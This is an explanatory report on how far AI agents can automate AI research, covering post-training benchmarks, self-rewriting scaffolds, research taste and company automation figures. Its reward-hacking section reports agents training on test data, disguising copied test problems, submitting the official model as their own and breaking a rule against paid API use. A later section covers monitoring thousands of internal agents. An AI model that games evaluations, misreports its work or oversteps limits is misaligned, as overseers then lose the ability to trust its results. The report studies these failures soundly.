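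Much of the improvement was probably basic. When Rank and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompt and did no training, the base models averaged 18.1%. Base models often produce the right answer in the wrong format, and an agent can correct that with simple training. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily this way, but thought approaching 50% would probably take harder methods, such as reinforcement learning or learning from a stronger model. Few agents tried those methods. Nearly all trained on examples of good answers, then spent their time adjusting the data and settings.

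Some agents beat the official models on single skills. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, a coding model from OpenAI, trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on function calling, while Google's version scored 67%. Google had to build a model that could also chat, reason and behave safely, whereas the agent could let those abilities get worse to raise one benchmark score. The result shows that an agent can post-train a model well for a single skill, but not that it could have produced Google's model.

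Newer agents have come closer to the official scores. *TrainExplorer* (2026) gives results for one of the four base models, Qwen3-4B:

| Skill tested | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 47.0 | 93.5 | 84.0 |
| School arithmetic | 51.5 | 75.0 | 82.2 |
| Writing short programs | 29.0 | 56.1 | 70.1 |
| Graduate-level science | 27.7 | 30.5 | 33.3 |
| Health advice | 32.6 | 27.5 | 29.6 |
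| Competition mathematics | 16.7 | 15.0 | 26.7 |
| Creative writing | 37.2 | 13.6 | 49.2 |
| Weighted average | 30.8 | 36.5 | 44.8 |

The untrained model averaged 4.5, so GPT-5.6 Sol closed about 79% of the gap to the official version. Opus 4.6 had closed about 36% across all four base models. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Qwen3-4B may be easier to improve than the others. GPT-5.6 Sol's model did much worse in creative writing than its average suggests, scoring barely a quarter of what the official version did.

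Several research groups now build systems around PostTrainBench. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes some that give the agent a shared store of data or a fixed sequence of planning, training and evaluation. RSI-Dojo itself generates large numbers of post-training tasks, which developers can use to train a model to be better at post-training. Some of the next gains on PostTrainBench may therefore come from tuning agents to this kind of task, and those gains would be weaker evidence of how well the agents would work on a company's real models.

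RE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark, compares AI agents with human experts on open-ended machine-learning research tasks. METR has since combined it with other tasks to measure models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Anthropic reports that METR estimated a time horizon of "at least" 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. Those tasks include ordinary software work, so the figure doesn't measure research ability alone.

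Rank and colleagues also cite a 2025 benchmark based on a series of improvements people made to a program that trains a small language model. Even with hints, the best agents recovered only 46% of the speed-up people had achieved. The agents were much older than Mythos Preview, but the result suggests that beating a person's first day of work on a program is easier than matching what many people achieve over a longer period.

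### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the measured score without doing what the score was meant to measure. It can happen without any intention to cheat, because the search loop keeps whatever scores well. If the evaluator has a gap, a version that exploits it can outscore one that does the intended work. The more versions the loop tries, the more likely it is to find a version that exploits a gap.

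Agents in PostTrainBench could raise a model's score by training it on the test questions, which would teach it those answers and little else. The instructions forbade this, and the agents often repeated the rule in their own notes. Rank and colleagues had a language model audit the code and data from each run. In one set of evaluations, the auditor flagged contamination 23 times across five agents. Claude Opus 4.6 accounted for 12 of those flags in 84 runs.

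In one blatant case, MiniMax M2.5 loaded an entire science benchmark, repeated it ten times, and wrote in a code comment that the purpose was to overfit to it. In a less obvious case, Opus 4.6 copied programming problems from the test into its training data and once added a suffix to the function names, which made the copies harder to recognise. It also looked up which test questions the model it was training had failed and generated training data aimed at those failures. After several failed training attempts, Kimi K2.5 submitted the official model as its own.

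A few violations look more like mistakes. GPT-5.1 Codex Max often failed to notice that the function-calling benchmark, which is stored online under the label "train", contains the evaluation questions. In another run, the same agent noted early on that it was not allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's paid API, which gives access to the company's models. About four and a half hours later it did so anyway, probably because the rule was no longer in the limited text it could read. Such violations inflate the score whether the agent misunderstood, forgot or ignored the rule.

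Any run the auditor flagged received the base model's score, so detected cheating did not raise an agent's average. Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the auditor may have missed some cheating and flagged some legitimate runs. Their results only weakly support their argument that more capable agents are better at finding exploits. They cite Opus 4.6, which had both the highest score and the most flags, but Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 21.6% and had no flags, while Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 scored about 10% and cheated repeatedly. An agent's training may affect how often it cheats as much as its capability does.

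The usual defence is to score the final result on data the agent cannot see. This stops an agent from memorising the answers, but the test still has to measure the right thing and stay hidden. PostTrainBench's questions were on the public internet, which the agents could access.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

The agents described so far improve something other than themselves. "Self-improving" AI can mean an agent that rewrites its own scaffold (the program and prompts around the model), a model that changes its own weights (its parameters), or an AI system that creates a new frontier model. Only scaffold rewriting has much published evidence behind it.

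Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describe AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI that runs one search loop inside another. In the inner loop, a research agent works on AI research tasks, such as training a model to reach a target or improving another agent's prompts. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent's code, tests the new version on those tasks, and keeps it if its grade beats the best so far. The grade of an agent *a* on *T* tasks is an average:

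g(a) = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) / T

Here r₁ is the score of the agent's chosen solution to the first task, and so on. The scores come from private data, so the research agent can't optimise for them directly. Every version gets the same dollar budget for each task, which covers using the language model and running its programs, so a version can't score higher just by spending more.

In eight days the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, including a new way of choosing which solution to work on next and better management of the agent's memory. The best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by the research agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years. In two further runs, the loop accepted two and four rewrites.

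Some of the rise in the best grade could be luck, because each grade is partly chance and a loop that always keeps the highest of a hundred grades will tend to keep lucky ones. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested the agents on four benchmarks that had played no part in the selection. The final agent matched or beat the human-built one on all four, including a weather-forecasting task unlike anything in the original set. This is good evidence that the rewrites were real improvements. But the version from step 47 did better than the final version, from step 85, on two of the benchmarks, so the later rewrites did not help on every task.

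The improved agents also cheated less. On separate kernel-writing tasks, the rate of reward hacking fell from 55% to 32%, compared with 39% for the human-built agent. Srikanth and colleagues had not selected for this. The rate may have fallen because a private score decided which version survived, so fooling the visible score did not help an agent survive. A rate of 32% is still high enough that someone has to check the results.

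In the main run of AIDE², Weco's human-built agent did all the rewriting, using Claude Opus 4.7, while the agents it rewrote used the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. Huxiu's survey describes each accepted version as taking over the next round of research, but each one only became the next version for the human-built agent to rewrite. When Srikanth and colleagues put one of the improved agents in charge of the rewriting, it continued to find improvements. They could not tell whether it was better at this than the human-built agent, because the results were noisy and more runs would have cost too much. The experiment therefore leaves the most important step unproven, since gains would compound only if the improved agent were also better at improving agents.

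Testing every candidate is expensive. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes ELITE, a system designed to improve a coding agent without testing candidates on benchmark problems. The agent proposes several changes to its own code and applies each one separately to the same starting version. A program checks that each new version runs. The language model then reads the code of the working versions, decides which changes would complement or conflict with one another, and writes a single new version that combines the compatible ones.

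On 60 problems from SWE-bench Pro, a newer relative of SWE-bench, ELITE raised the agent's score from 60.0% to 85.6%. Two earlier systems that do test their candidates, the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, reached 86.7% and 88.3%, leads of about one or two problems. ELITE finished 8.8 times faster than the Darwin Gödel Machine and 3.2 times faster than the Huxley-Gödel Machine. The language model's judgement of the code could therefore replace most of the testing in this experiment, but not all of it. Performance collapsed when Ren and colleagues removed the checks that each version runs, and they still needed the benchmark to find out whether ELITE had worked.

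In both AIDE² and ELITE, the underlying language model stayed the same. The gains came from using abilities that the original scaffolds had left unused. Nobody knows how long such gains can continue, but a better scaffold can't supply every ability that a model lacks.

### Changing a model's weights, and making a new model

In PostTrainBench, agents change the weights of a small existing model that is not their own. In a project called Self-Rewriting, a model edited its own weights directly. According to Huxiu's survey, a model with 27 billion parameters improved by 6.6 percentage points on mathematics problems it had not seen, and kept improving for eight rounds in a row. It also repaired a damaged copy of itself, raising the copy's score on an image benchmark from 7% to 70%.

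The same method either had no effect on smaller models or made them worse, and Huxiu concludes that nobody has yet shown general self-training. Repairing a damaged copy also differs from improving an undamaged model, because a version with the lost ability already existed. The gain in mathematics is more interesting, but it covers only one subject and this report relies on a second-hand summary of it, so it is much weaker evidence than AIDE²'s results on four outside benchmarks.

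No published experiment shows an AI system producing a new frontier model by itself. AI has sped up parts of the process, as when AlphaEvolve made Gemini's kernels faster. PostTrainBench tests whether agents can do another part, post-training, on models of at most 4 billion parameters. Its agents had ten chip-hours, while Rank and colleagues note that official post-training takes thousands, and pre-training a frontier model takes far more.

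The search loop also becomes impractical at that scale. AIDE² graded its candidates in eight days because each one needed only a modest budget. If each candidate were a frontier model that took two months to train, training a hundred in sequence would take almost seventeen years, and few companies could afford to train even several at once. An agent can instead run experiments on small models, as researchers do, but a high score on a small model is not enough to decide whether to use the idea in the next big training run.

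## Choosing research questions and judging results

A search loop can try a hundred ideas overnight because somebody has already decided how to score them. Many research questions have no agreed score, so the researcher has to judge which questions are worth pursuing, which results to trust and when to give up. AI researchers call this judgement "research taste". It matters because, as *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* points out, many promising ideas in AI research fail, and testing them takes a lot of labour and computing power. The paper adds that even experts learn to predict the outcome only through long experience.

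### Nine agents against two researchers

In April 2026 Anthropic published what it calls the first demonstration of Claude running an open-ended research project from start to finish. The project addressed a problem in AI safety, which is that people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers study a small version of this problem, in which a weak model teaches a strong one.

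Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a weak model with 0.5 billion parameters and a strong one with 4 billion. The weak model guessed which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The strong model then had to become good at the same task without seeing any correct answers, only the weak model's often mistaken guesses. The measure of success is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

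PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here "teacher" is the weak model's own score, "ceiling" is the strong model's score after training on correct answers, and "student" is its score after training with only the weak model's help. If the teacher is 60%, the ceiling 80% and the student 75%, then three quarters of the gap between teacher and ceiling has been recovered, which is a PGR of 0.75.

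Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days and reached 0.97. They proposed their own ideas, ran the experiments and shared findings on a forum. Their combined 800 hours of work cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

The researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had the researchers' code to start from. The agents also had far more time, since two people working eight-hour days for a week put in only 112 hours. But few employers could hire a researcher for $22 an hour, so the result would matter even if people could have matched it eventually.

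One of the agents' methods checked how well each of the weak model's guesses fitted the way the strong model internally groups similar examples, then trained the strong model on the half that fitted best. It scored 0.75. Wen and colleagues call this idea "alien", and report that the agents succeeded in many directions the researchers had expected to fail. If the researchers had dropped those directions on the basis of their own taste, they would have missed several good methods.

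People still chose the problem, built the scoring, and gave each agent a different, loosely worded direction to explore. When nine agents started without assigned directions, they soon settled on the same few approaches, made slower progress and ended with a lower score. But in preliminary runs, agents did worse with more detailed guidance, whether they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps or worked from a list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance. The list lowered performance partly because many of its ideas sounded principled but failed.

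The research institute Ai2 found a similar narrowness when it simulated twelve months of AI research. The simulated papers were less diverse and less novel than the ones people wrote, and Ai2 traced the problem to the step in which the model generates the work. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) observe in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* that most evaluations judge ideas one at a time. Such evaluations would miss this problem.

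Wen and colleagues suggest that variety may matter more than taste. They argue that if taste just means picking directions that turn out well, it is debatable whether research needs it, because a varied enough set of attempts will include the good directions. Trying that many directions was practical in their project, where each training run took less than two hours, but it would not be for frontier models.

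### How far the results carried over

The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which let them tune their methods to the test. They also exploited weaknesses in the data and the scoring that the researchers had not predicted, and found new ones after the researchers fixed the old ones. Their PGR of 0.97 therefore probably overstates how good the methods are.

To check, Wen and colleagues applied two of the methods to new sets of mathematics and programming problems. The best method worked on both, while the other worked only on mathematics. They then tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by half a point, within the noise. They suspect they set up this trial poorly, because they drew on the model's knowledge only by having it choose between A and B without reasoning first. They may be right, but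 so far the agents have succeeded only on small models.

Anthropic's next study gave Claude problems closer to those of a finished product. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude, without human help, had trained models to do better on public benchmarks of common alignment failures. The study covered ten of these, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules). On deception, the best method beat the ideas of experienced researchers and also worked on a model 4.5 times as large. The trained model also behaved better in a separate audit with longer conversations.

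These results resolve some of the doubts about the April project, because a method that had merely exploited the benchmark would probably fail a different kind of audit. They are weaker evidence about research taste, because people again decided what to improve, and the agents could again use benchmarks to check whether they were succeeding.

### Picking the next step

Much of a researcher's judgement goes into small decisions, such as what to test next when a model scores badly for no obvious reason. Anthropic studied these decisions using sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had investigated open-ended problems with Claude. It picked out 129 moments when the researcher's choice of next step sent the session off course. It gave various Claude models only the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which had access to how the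 session ended, then judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better.

Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Anthropic deliberately chose moments at which the researcher went wrong, so these results don't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers.

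Anthropic also ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

Nobody has published how often researchers go astray, so we can't combine the two figures into an overall score. We can work out how often they would have to. If the 20% holds for Mythos Preview, and *w* is the share of moments at which the researcher goes wrong, the model wins overall when

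0.64*w* + 0.20(1 − *w*) > 0.5

which requires *w* to be above about 68%. Claude would therefore have the better judgement on average only if the researchers went wrong at more than two moments in three. That seems unlikely for people who do this for a living, although many moments in a real session are probably neither clear mistakes nor strong moves.

Both figures are harder to interpret because the judge could see how things had turned out. Almost any alternative looked good next to a detour that had led nowhere, and alternatives looked worse next to a strong move that had worked. Anthropic ran the second test to check for a different bias, that Claude might simply prefer suggestions from Claude. The 20% figure is evidence against that bias.

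The rise from 51% to 64% is more useful than either number alone, because all the models were tested on the same moments with the same kind of judge. That is about 17 more wins out of 129, so chance could explain part of it. Anthropic presents the result as an early signal of improving judgement, not as a like-for-like comparison with people.

Choosing between whole projects is a different skill, and models do worse at it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. They gave the researchers a chance to discuss their disagreements, then kept 92 pairs on which the researchers had strong opinions. Baig et al. estimate that a human researcher would agree with those preferences 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, a recent Anthropic model, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The benchmark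 measures agreement with experts, not whether the preferred proposal would have led to better research. Experts can be wrong about that, as they were about many directions in the weak-to-strong project.

### Two questions without a score

To test unscored research directly, someone has to give an agent a real question and have an expert read the answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues did this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), using two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One was about the personas that language models can adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when tables of data no longer resemble the data a model was trained on.

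An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 received the central question of each of two papers, but not the papers themselves. It had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, rented chips and web access. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions and rejected both, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

The agents did all of the research engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People fixed a bug in the scaffold, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable rewrite. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators on the study expected the agents to get stuck on errors, so even specialists underestimated the agents' engineering ability.

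The agents also began with sensible hypotheses, close to the ones the human authors had started from, but went wrong in deciding what to do with them. The agent working on personas had set aside 42 hours to explore and planned to compare three methods. After five hours, it had some positive results from the first method and dropped the other two. A later experiment overturned its main claim. The agent working on tables tried a few ways of detecting the change without success and concluded that no such signal was available inside the model, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

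Both agents could consult AI reviewers, including a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. This reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later raised. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although the experiments needed replacing. They stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

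Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. The agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and supplied code to reproduce every result. Their papers were still bad, because the agents accepted weak negative results too easily.

An older Claude model had done far better on the weak-to-strong problem a few months earlier. That project had nine agents and a larger budget, but the agents in the NeurIPS test did not use up the budget they had. Scoring probably explains more of the difference. In the weak-to-strong project, an agent whose idea failed got a score and could see whether its next attempt was better. The agents in the NeurIPS test had no score, so they had to judge for themselves whether a disappointing result meant that the idea was wrong or the experiment was too small.

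Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers had also spent months on their own answers and might have favoured their own approach. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, they saw nearly all of the same failures, so the problem is not specific to Claude or its scaffold. They plan to test newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

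Scientists in other fields have had the same difficulty judging results. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes eight projects, mostly in biology, in which coding agents repaired or rewrote scientific programs. The agents finished well-defined tasks quickly but could not reliably tell whether their work was scientifically correct. In one project, agents rewrote a program that matches fragments of genetic code to their place in a genome. The team ran the old and new versions on the same 10,000 fragments, and the results agreed more than 99.8% of the time. Researchers can't check a new finding this way because there is no older version to compare it with.

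### AI-written papers in peer review

Conference reviewers usually don't know who wrote a paper, which avoids one weakness of the NeurIPS test. Some developers have therefore submitted papers by AI systems to ordinary peer review. The best-known case is Sakana AI's The AI Scientist-v2, a system that generates an idea, runs the experiments and writes the paper. According to Kirgis and colleagues, three of its papers went to reviewers at a 2025 workshop of ICLR, another leading AI conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it, as they had agreed beforehand.

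Another company, Intology, reported that a paper by its system Zochi had been accepted to the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a top conference on language technology, which is harder than getting into a workshop. People helped prepare the manuscript, reviewed it internally and helped answer the reviewers.

An acceptance is weak evidence that a system does good research, because peer review at AI conferences depends partly on chance. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS sent the same papers to two separate committees. They disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also easily generate dozens of papers, submit them all and announce only the acceptances. Sakana's record is more informative than most because we know that one paper in three was accepted.

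Kirgis and colleagues make these criticisms while arguing for their own method, but the figures on disagreement come from the conference's own experiments. The systems date from 2025, so their record is a poor guide to how today's models would do. But better models won't make acceptance a better measure of research, especially if AI-written submissions leave reviewers less time for each paper.

### Who had the ideas for GPT-6 Astra

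None of these tests shows whether AI contributes ideas to the models that companies release. OpenAI interviewed its researchers about this for *Research acceleration*, a report published on 18 November 2026. It also estimates that agents complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, so the researchers interviewed work at a company whose staff already delegate a lot to AI.

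Infobae, an Argentine news site, reported on the interviews. The researchers who worked on pre-training GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every idea they named as central, though AI models had helped implement those ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, the pre-training researchers described developing ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited it with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but started to work well only after Codex suggested a change. The post-training and safety monitoring researchers credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

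It is hard to say how much changed between the two models. The accounts rely on memory, an idea that emerges from a long conversation may not have a clear author, and researchers may be inclined to credit themselves. Asking about central ideas also leaves out the hundreds of smaller choices behind a model, and Codex could have made more of those than anyone remembers. Still, a researcher who credits Codex with a key insight gives up some credit for his own work, which makes that testimony harder to dismiss.

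Few of OpenAI's staff appear to let agents plan research. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes a September report in which OpenAI found that use of agents had grown across the stages of research but that agents rarely did high-level planning. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, OpenAI listed research judgement and experiment planning among the agents' weaknesses in its November report, and warned that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

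Some OpenAI researchers told the company that agents lack research taste and produce "AI slop", which people have to review closely before using it at a larger scale. But another had no confidence that people would stay better than agents at generating ideas for much longer.

### Will taste remain a human advantage?

Anthropic argues that AI could speed up research a great deal even if it never acquires good research taste. Ideas that change the whole field, such as the Transformer (the network design behind today's language models), arrive years apart. In between, researchers make a model larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Claude is already good at much of this work. If people did the small share of work that sets the direction and left the rest to Claude, each person could direct far more research than before.

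The NeurIPS test is a reason to doubt that the work divides so neatly. The agents failed because of routine decisions, not because they lacked an idea as important as the Transformer. For example, they misjudged how large an experiment had to be for its result to mean anything, and whether to return to a method they had dropped. Incremental research is full of such decisions. When a larger model fails in five ways, someone has to decide which failure to investigate first and when a fix has worked.

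On the other hand, Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research. If companies can turn most of their problems into tasks with a clear score, agents that are poor at open-ended questions could still do most of the work. Wen and colleagues expect people to shift from proposing and testing ideas to designing measures that agents can pursue without exploiting them. But choosing a good measure also takes taste, and a researcher who picks a bad one can get 800 hours of efficient work on the wrong problem.

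Making experiments easier to run also makes the remaining choices more important. Anthropic reports that its employees, working with very capable models, now produce far more ideas, tools and projects than the company can pursue. A researcher who could test only two ideas a month did not need to rank fifty. Now somebody has to reject most ideas, unless computing power grows as fast as their number.

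Anthropic suggests that research taste may be one more ability that models lack for a time and then acquire, as happened with explaining jokes. The rising scores on the next-step test and Codex's part in GPT-6.2 Astra both support this. There is no evidence here of a permanent barrier, but the gains so far are small, and the failures in the NeurIPS test were not close.

The main obstacle to training a model for taste is finding something to train it against. Engineers could use AI reviewers as graders in reinforcement learning if the reviewers could reliably tell good research from bad. The NeurIPS test doesn't show that they can. The AI reviewers found many of the right faults, which is promising, but both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. The most lenient of the AI reviewing tools recommended accepting early drafts.

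Experts' opinions are another possible training target, but an imperfect one, since the researchers on the weak-to-strong project were often surprised. Real outcomes would be better. Researchers usually publish only what worked, but agents can record every failed attempt too, and Wen and colleagues propose using those records as training data. A model could learn from thousands of two-hour experiments which ideas tend to work on small models, but it would have far fewer frontier training runs to learn from about which ideas still work at full scale.

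## How much of their own research the AI companies hand to AI

Researchers' trust in an agent's judgement affects how much work they give it. Since September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on AI's role in their research, but the figures measure different things. Anthropic's latest estimate is that Claude leads 26% of all its AI R&D. OpenAI's latest estimate is that agents complete 46% of the tasks researchers give them that would take a person two to four hours. OpenAI's higher figure doesn't necessarily mean it has automated more of its research. If its researchers gave agents 10% of their work and the agents completed half of it, AI would be doing 5% of the research.

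### From work records to 26%

Anthropic introduced its R&D Automation Index on 17 September as a prototype. The company examined internal work records, including Slack messages, and rated its research tasks on Epoch's scale, as Mint reports. The index gives more weight to tasks that take up more human working time, and Claude produced some of the ratings, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026). In simplified form, the calculation is:

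share led by AI = (working time on tasks rated 4 or higher) / (working time on all tasks)

The share of Anthropic's research at level 4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. In August, more than 90% of the research was at level 3 or above and none was at level 5, so roughly two thirds was at level 3, where a person still directs Claude closely.

The steep rise since February could have happened without an equally steep improvement in Claude, because the 26% includes tasks that have reached level 4 but not those at level 3. If many tasks were just short of level 4 in February, a moderately better model could have brought them all to level 4 within a few months. Claude may also have become much better at tasks that are still at level 3, and the 26% would not reflect that.

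The two levels are hard to tell apart because the difference is whether a person directed the work closely or only supervised it, and an engineer who sends an agent's work back three times could say she did either. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges there is no standard method for such ratings and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. Still, a rater that credited Claude indiscriminately would have produced a figure above 1% in February. Leniency could explain some of the 26%, but it would explain the increase only if the rater had become more lenient over those six months.

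Work records may overstate AI's share of the work. An agent's session leaves a log of every command, while a researcher who rejects an idea in their head leaves no record of it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) counts these logs as an advantage of agents, because they make the work easier to audit than a person's. They also make the agents' share of the work easier to see than the people's in an index built on work records.

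The index also depends on whether tasks are weighted by the hours they used to take or the hours people spend on them now. Suppose a team spends 50 hours a week writing code, 30 monitoring training runs and 20 deciding what to do next, and Claude then takes the lead in monitoring. Claude leads 30% of the team's work if the weights are the old hours, but if they are current hours and monitoring now takes people only three hours of reading Claude's reports, it leads 3 hours out of 73, or about 4%. With current hours, a task counts for less as AI takes it over, so the index could stay low in a company that had automated a great deal.

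A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected to any "fraction of work done by AIs" on the more basic ground that having AI changes what work a company does. Anthropic's staff said in 2025 that over a quarter of their Claude-assisted work would not otherwise have been done. Such work can raise Claude's share without reducing the amount of work people do.

Anthropic plans to publish the index regularly, and a change measured the same way each time is easier to interpret than a single value. In late November, The Rundown AI was still citing the August figure.

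### Who watches 30,000 agents

Anthropic also reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any one time in August. An automated monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out. In August the monitor analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 20,000 in total. A second system reads the records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person.

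Business Today reports that one or two in every thousand transcripts are flagged, which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. A person therefore sees about one in every one or two million through this system. The monitors look for dangerous behaviour, not poor research, and engineers also look at what their own agents produce. At this volume, though, a person who "supervises" at level 4 can check results and approve decisions but can't read most of what the agents did to get there.

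A low rate of blocked actions is hard to interpret without knowing how many harmful actions the monitor missed. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Anthropic intends to have independent evaluators verify its safety practices and key metrics. The evaluators could test the monitor by planting harmful actions and counting how many it stops.

### OpenAI's research intern

In autumn 2025 OpenAI set a goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026. On 6 September 2026 it announced that, by its own measurements, it had succeeded. OpenAI uses "intern" to mean an AI system that can do clearly specified research tasks under a person's direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days.

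The definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed or how much direction it may need. Even in October, agents completed only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own. That doesn't contradict the announcement, because a human intern who needs help with most day-long assignments can still be useful. But outsiders can't use the milestone to predict whether an agent will finish a given task that takes a few days. OpenAI also both wrote the definition and judged whether the system met it.

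In the September report, OpenAI also added up its agents' running time and converted it into eight-hour workdays. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday; before June, the agents' total had been smaller than the humans'. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this amounts to 24.8 agent-hours per human workday and that the count includes subagents, which are agents started by other agents. If an agent splits a search among ten subagents that each run for an hour, that counts as ten hours or more, even if they find nothing.

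In October the figure was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, weekends included, which Infobae describes as eleven times the May level. The August figure was per human workday. For researchers who work five days in seven, October's figure comes to about eight agent-workdays per human workday, about two and a half times the August level. More than two thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once at their daily peak, and over a tenth were running at least 16, according to the Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

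Spending rose even faster. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day in mid-August, $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October. At the October rate, a year of 250 working days would come to $600,000. Researchers at the 90th percentile reached $23,000 a day. OpenAI doesn't pay its own list prices, and these amounts can rise when researchers switch to a more expensive model, even if they don't use agents more. The amounts show that OpenAI is willing to commit a lot of computing power to agents, which suggests it finds them useful, but they don't measure how much research the agents produce.

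Some of the most persuasive evidence in the September report is informal. Several OpenAI teams held office hours where researchers could get help with failing experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts also declined in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that picked up the questions. Nobody designed these figures to measure AI, and researchers have little reason to keep asking agents for help if the answers don't work. But the figures cover only one kind of task, and an easy one for agents. By autumn, OpenAI estimated that agents answered technical questions successfully 72% of the time.

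### When a task counts as a success

For its September report, OpenAI estimated success rates from a random 2% of conversations between researchers and coding agents from January to July. It used an AI classifier to estimate how long each task would take a person and to look for evidence of how the task turned out. OpenAI then excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes and calculated the share of the rest that had succeeded.

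Leaving out the uncertain tasks can change the measured success rate. If 40 out of 100 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, the published rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Tasks with a clear result, such as writing a program that runs, are also more likely to stay in the sample than tasks like summarizing literature, where someone may discover the errors months later.

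The September report found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. In its November report, with a longer series and a revised method, OpenAI presents tasks that agents complete "on their own":

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

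The two reports are compatible because a task that succeeds with a person's help counts as a success in the first but not in the second. In March, agents completed 13% of longer tasks alone. If more than half of all successes at the time needed help, then more than 26% of longer tasks succeeded in total. Likewise, the 65% of longer tasks that agents didn't complete alone in October include some that they finished after a researcher corrected them, so 65% isn't a failure rate.

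Interventions also differ in importance, though each counts as one. A researcher might save an agent some time by telling it where a file is, or rescue the experiment by noticing that the agent is measuring the wrong quantity. The second kind of intervention requires the judgement that agents lacked when they tried to answer open research questions without help.

### Good at monitoring, poor at serving code

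Rates vary widely around the averages, depending on the kind of work. The table below combines rates from OpenAI's November report, the Russian article and TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Communication and analysis are broad categories, while most other rows are single tasks.

| Kind of work | Completed by agents on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
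| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

Most of the work near the top involves reading something and reporting on it, while most of the work near the bottom has to function as part of a larger system. An agent can accurately describe a jump in the loss without knowing much about the rest of the company's software, but code that serves a model to customers has to be fast and work with the software around it. This is one reason AI can write most of a company's code but complete relatively few of its coding tasks alone.

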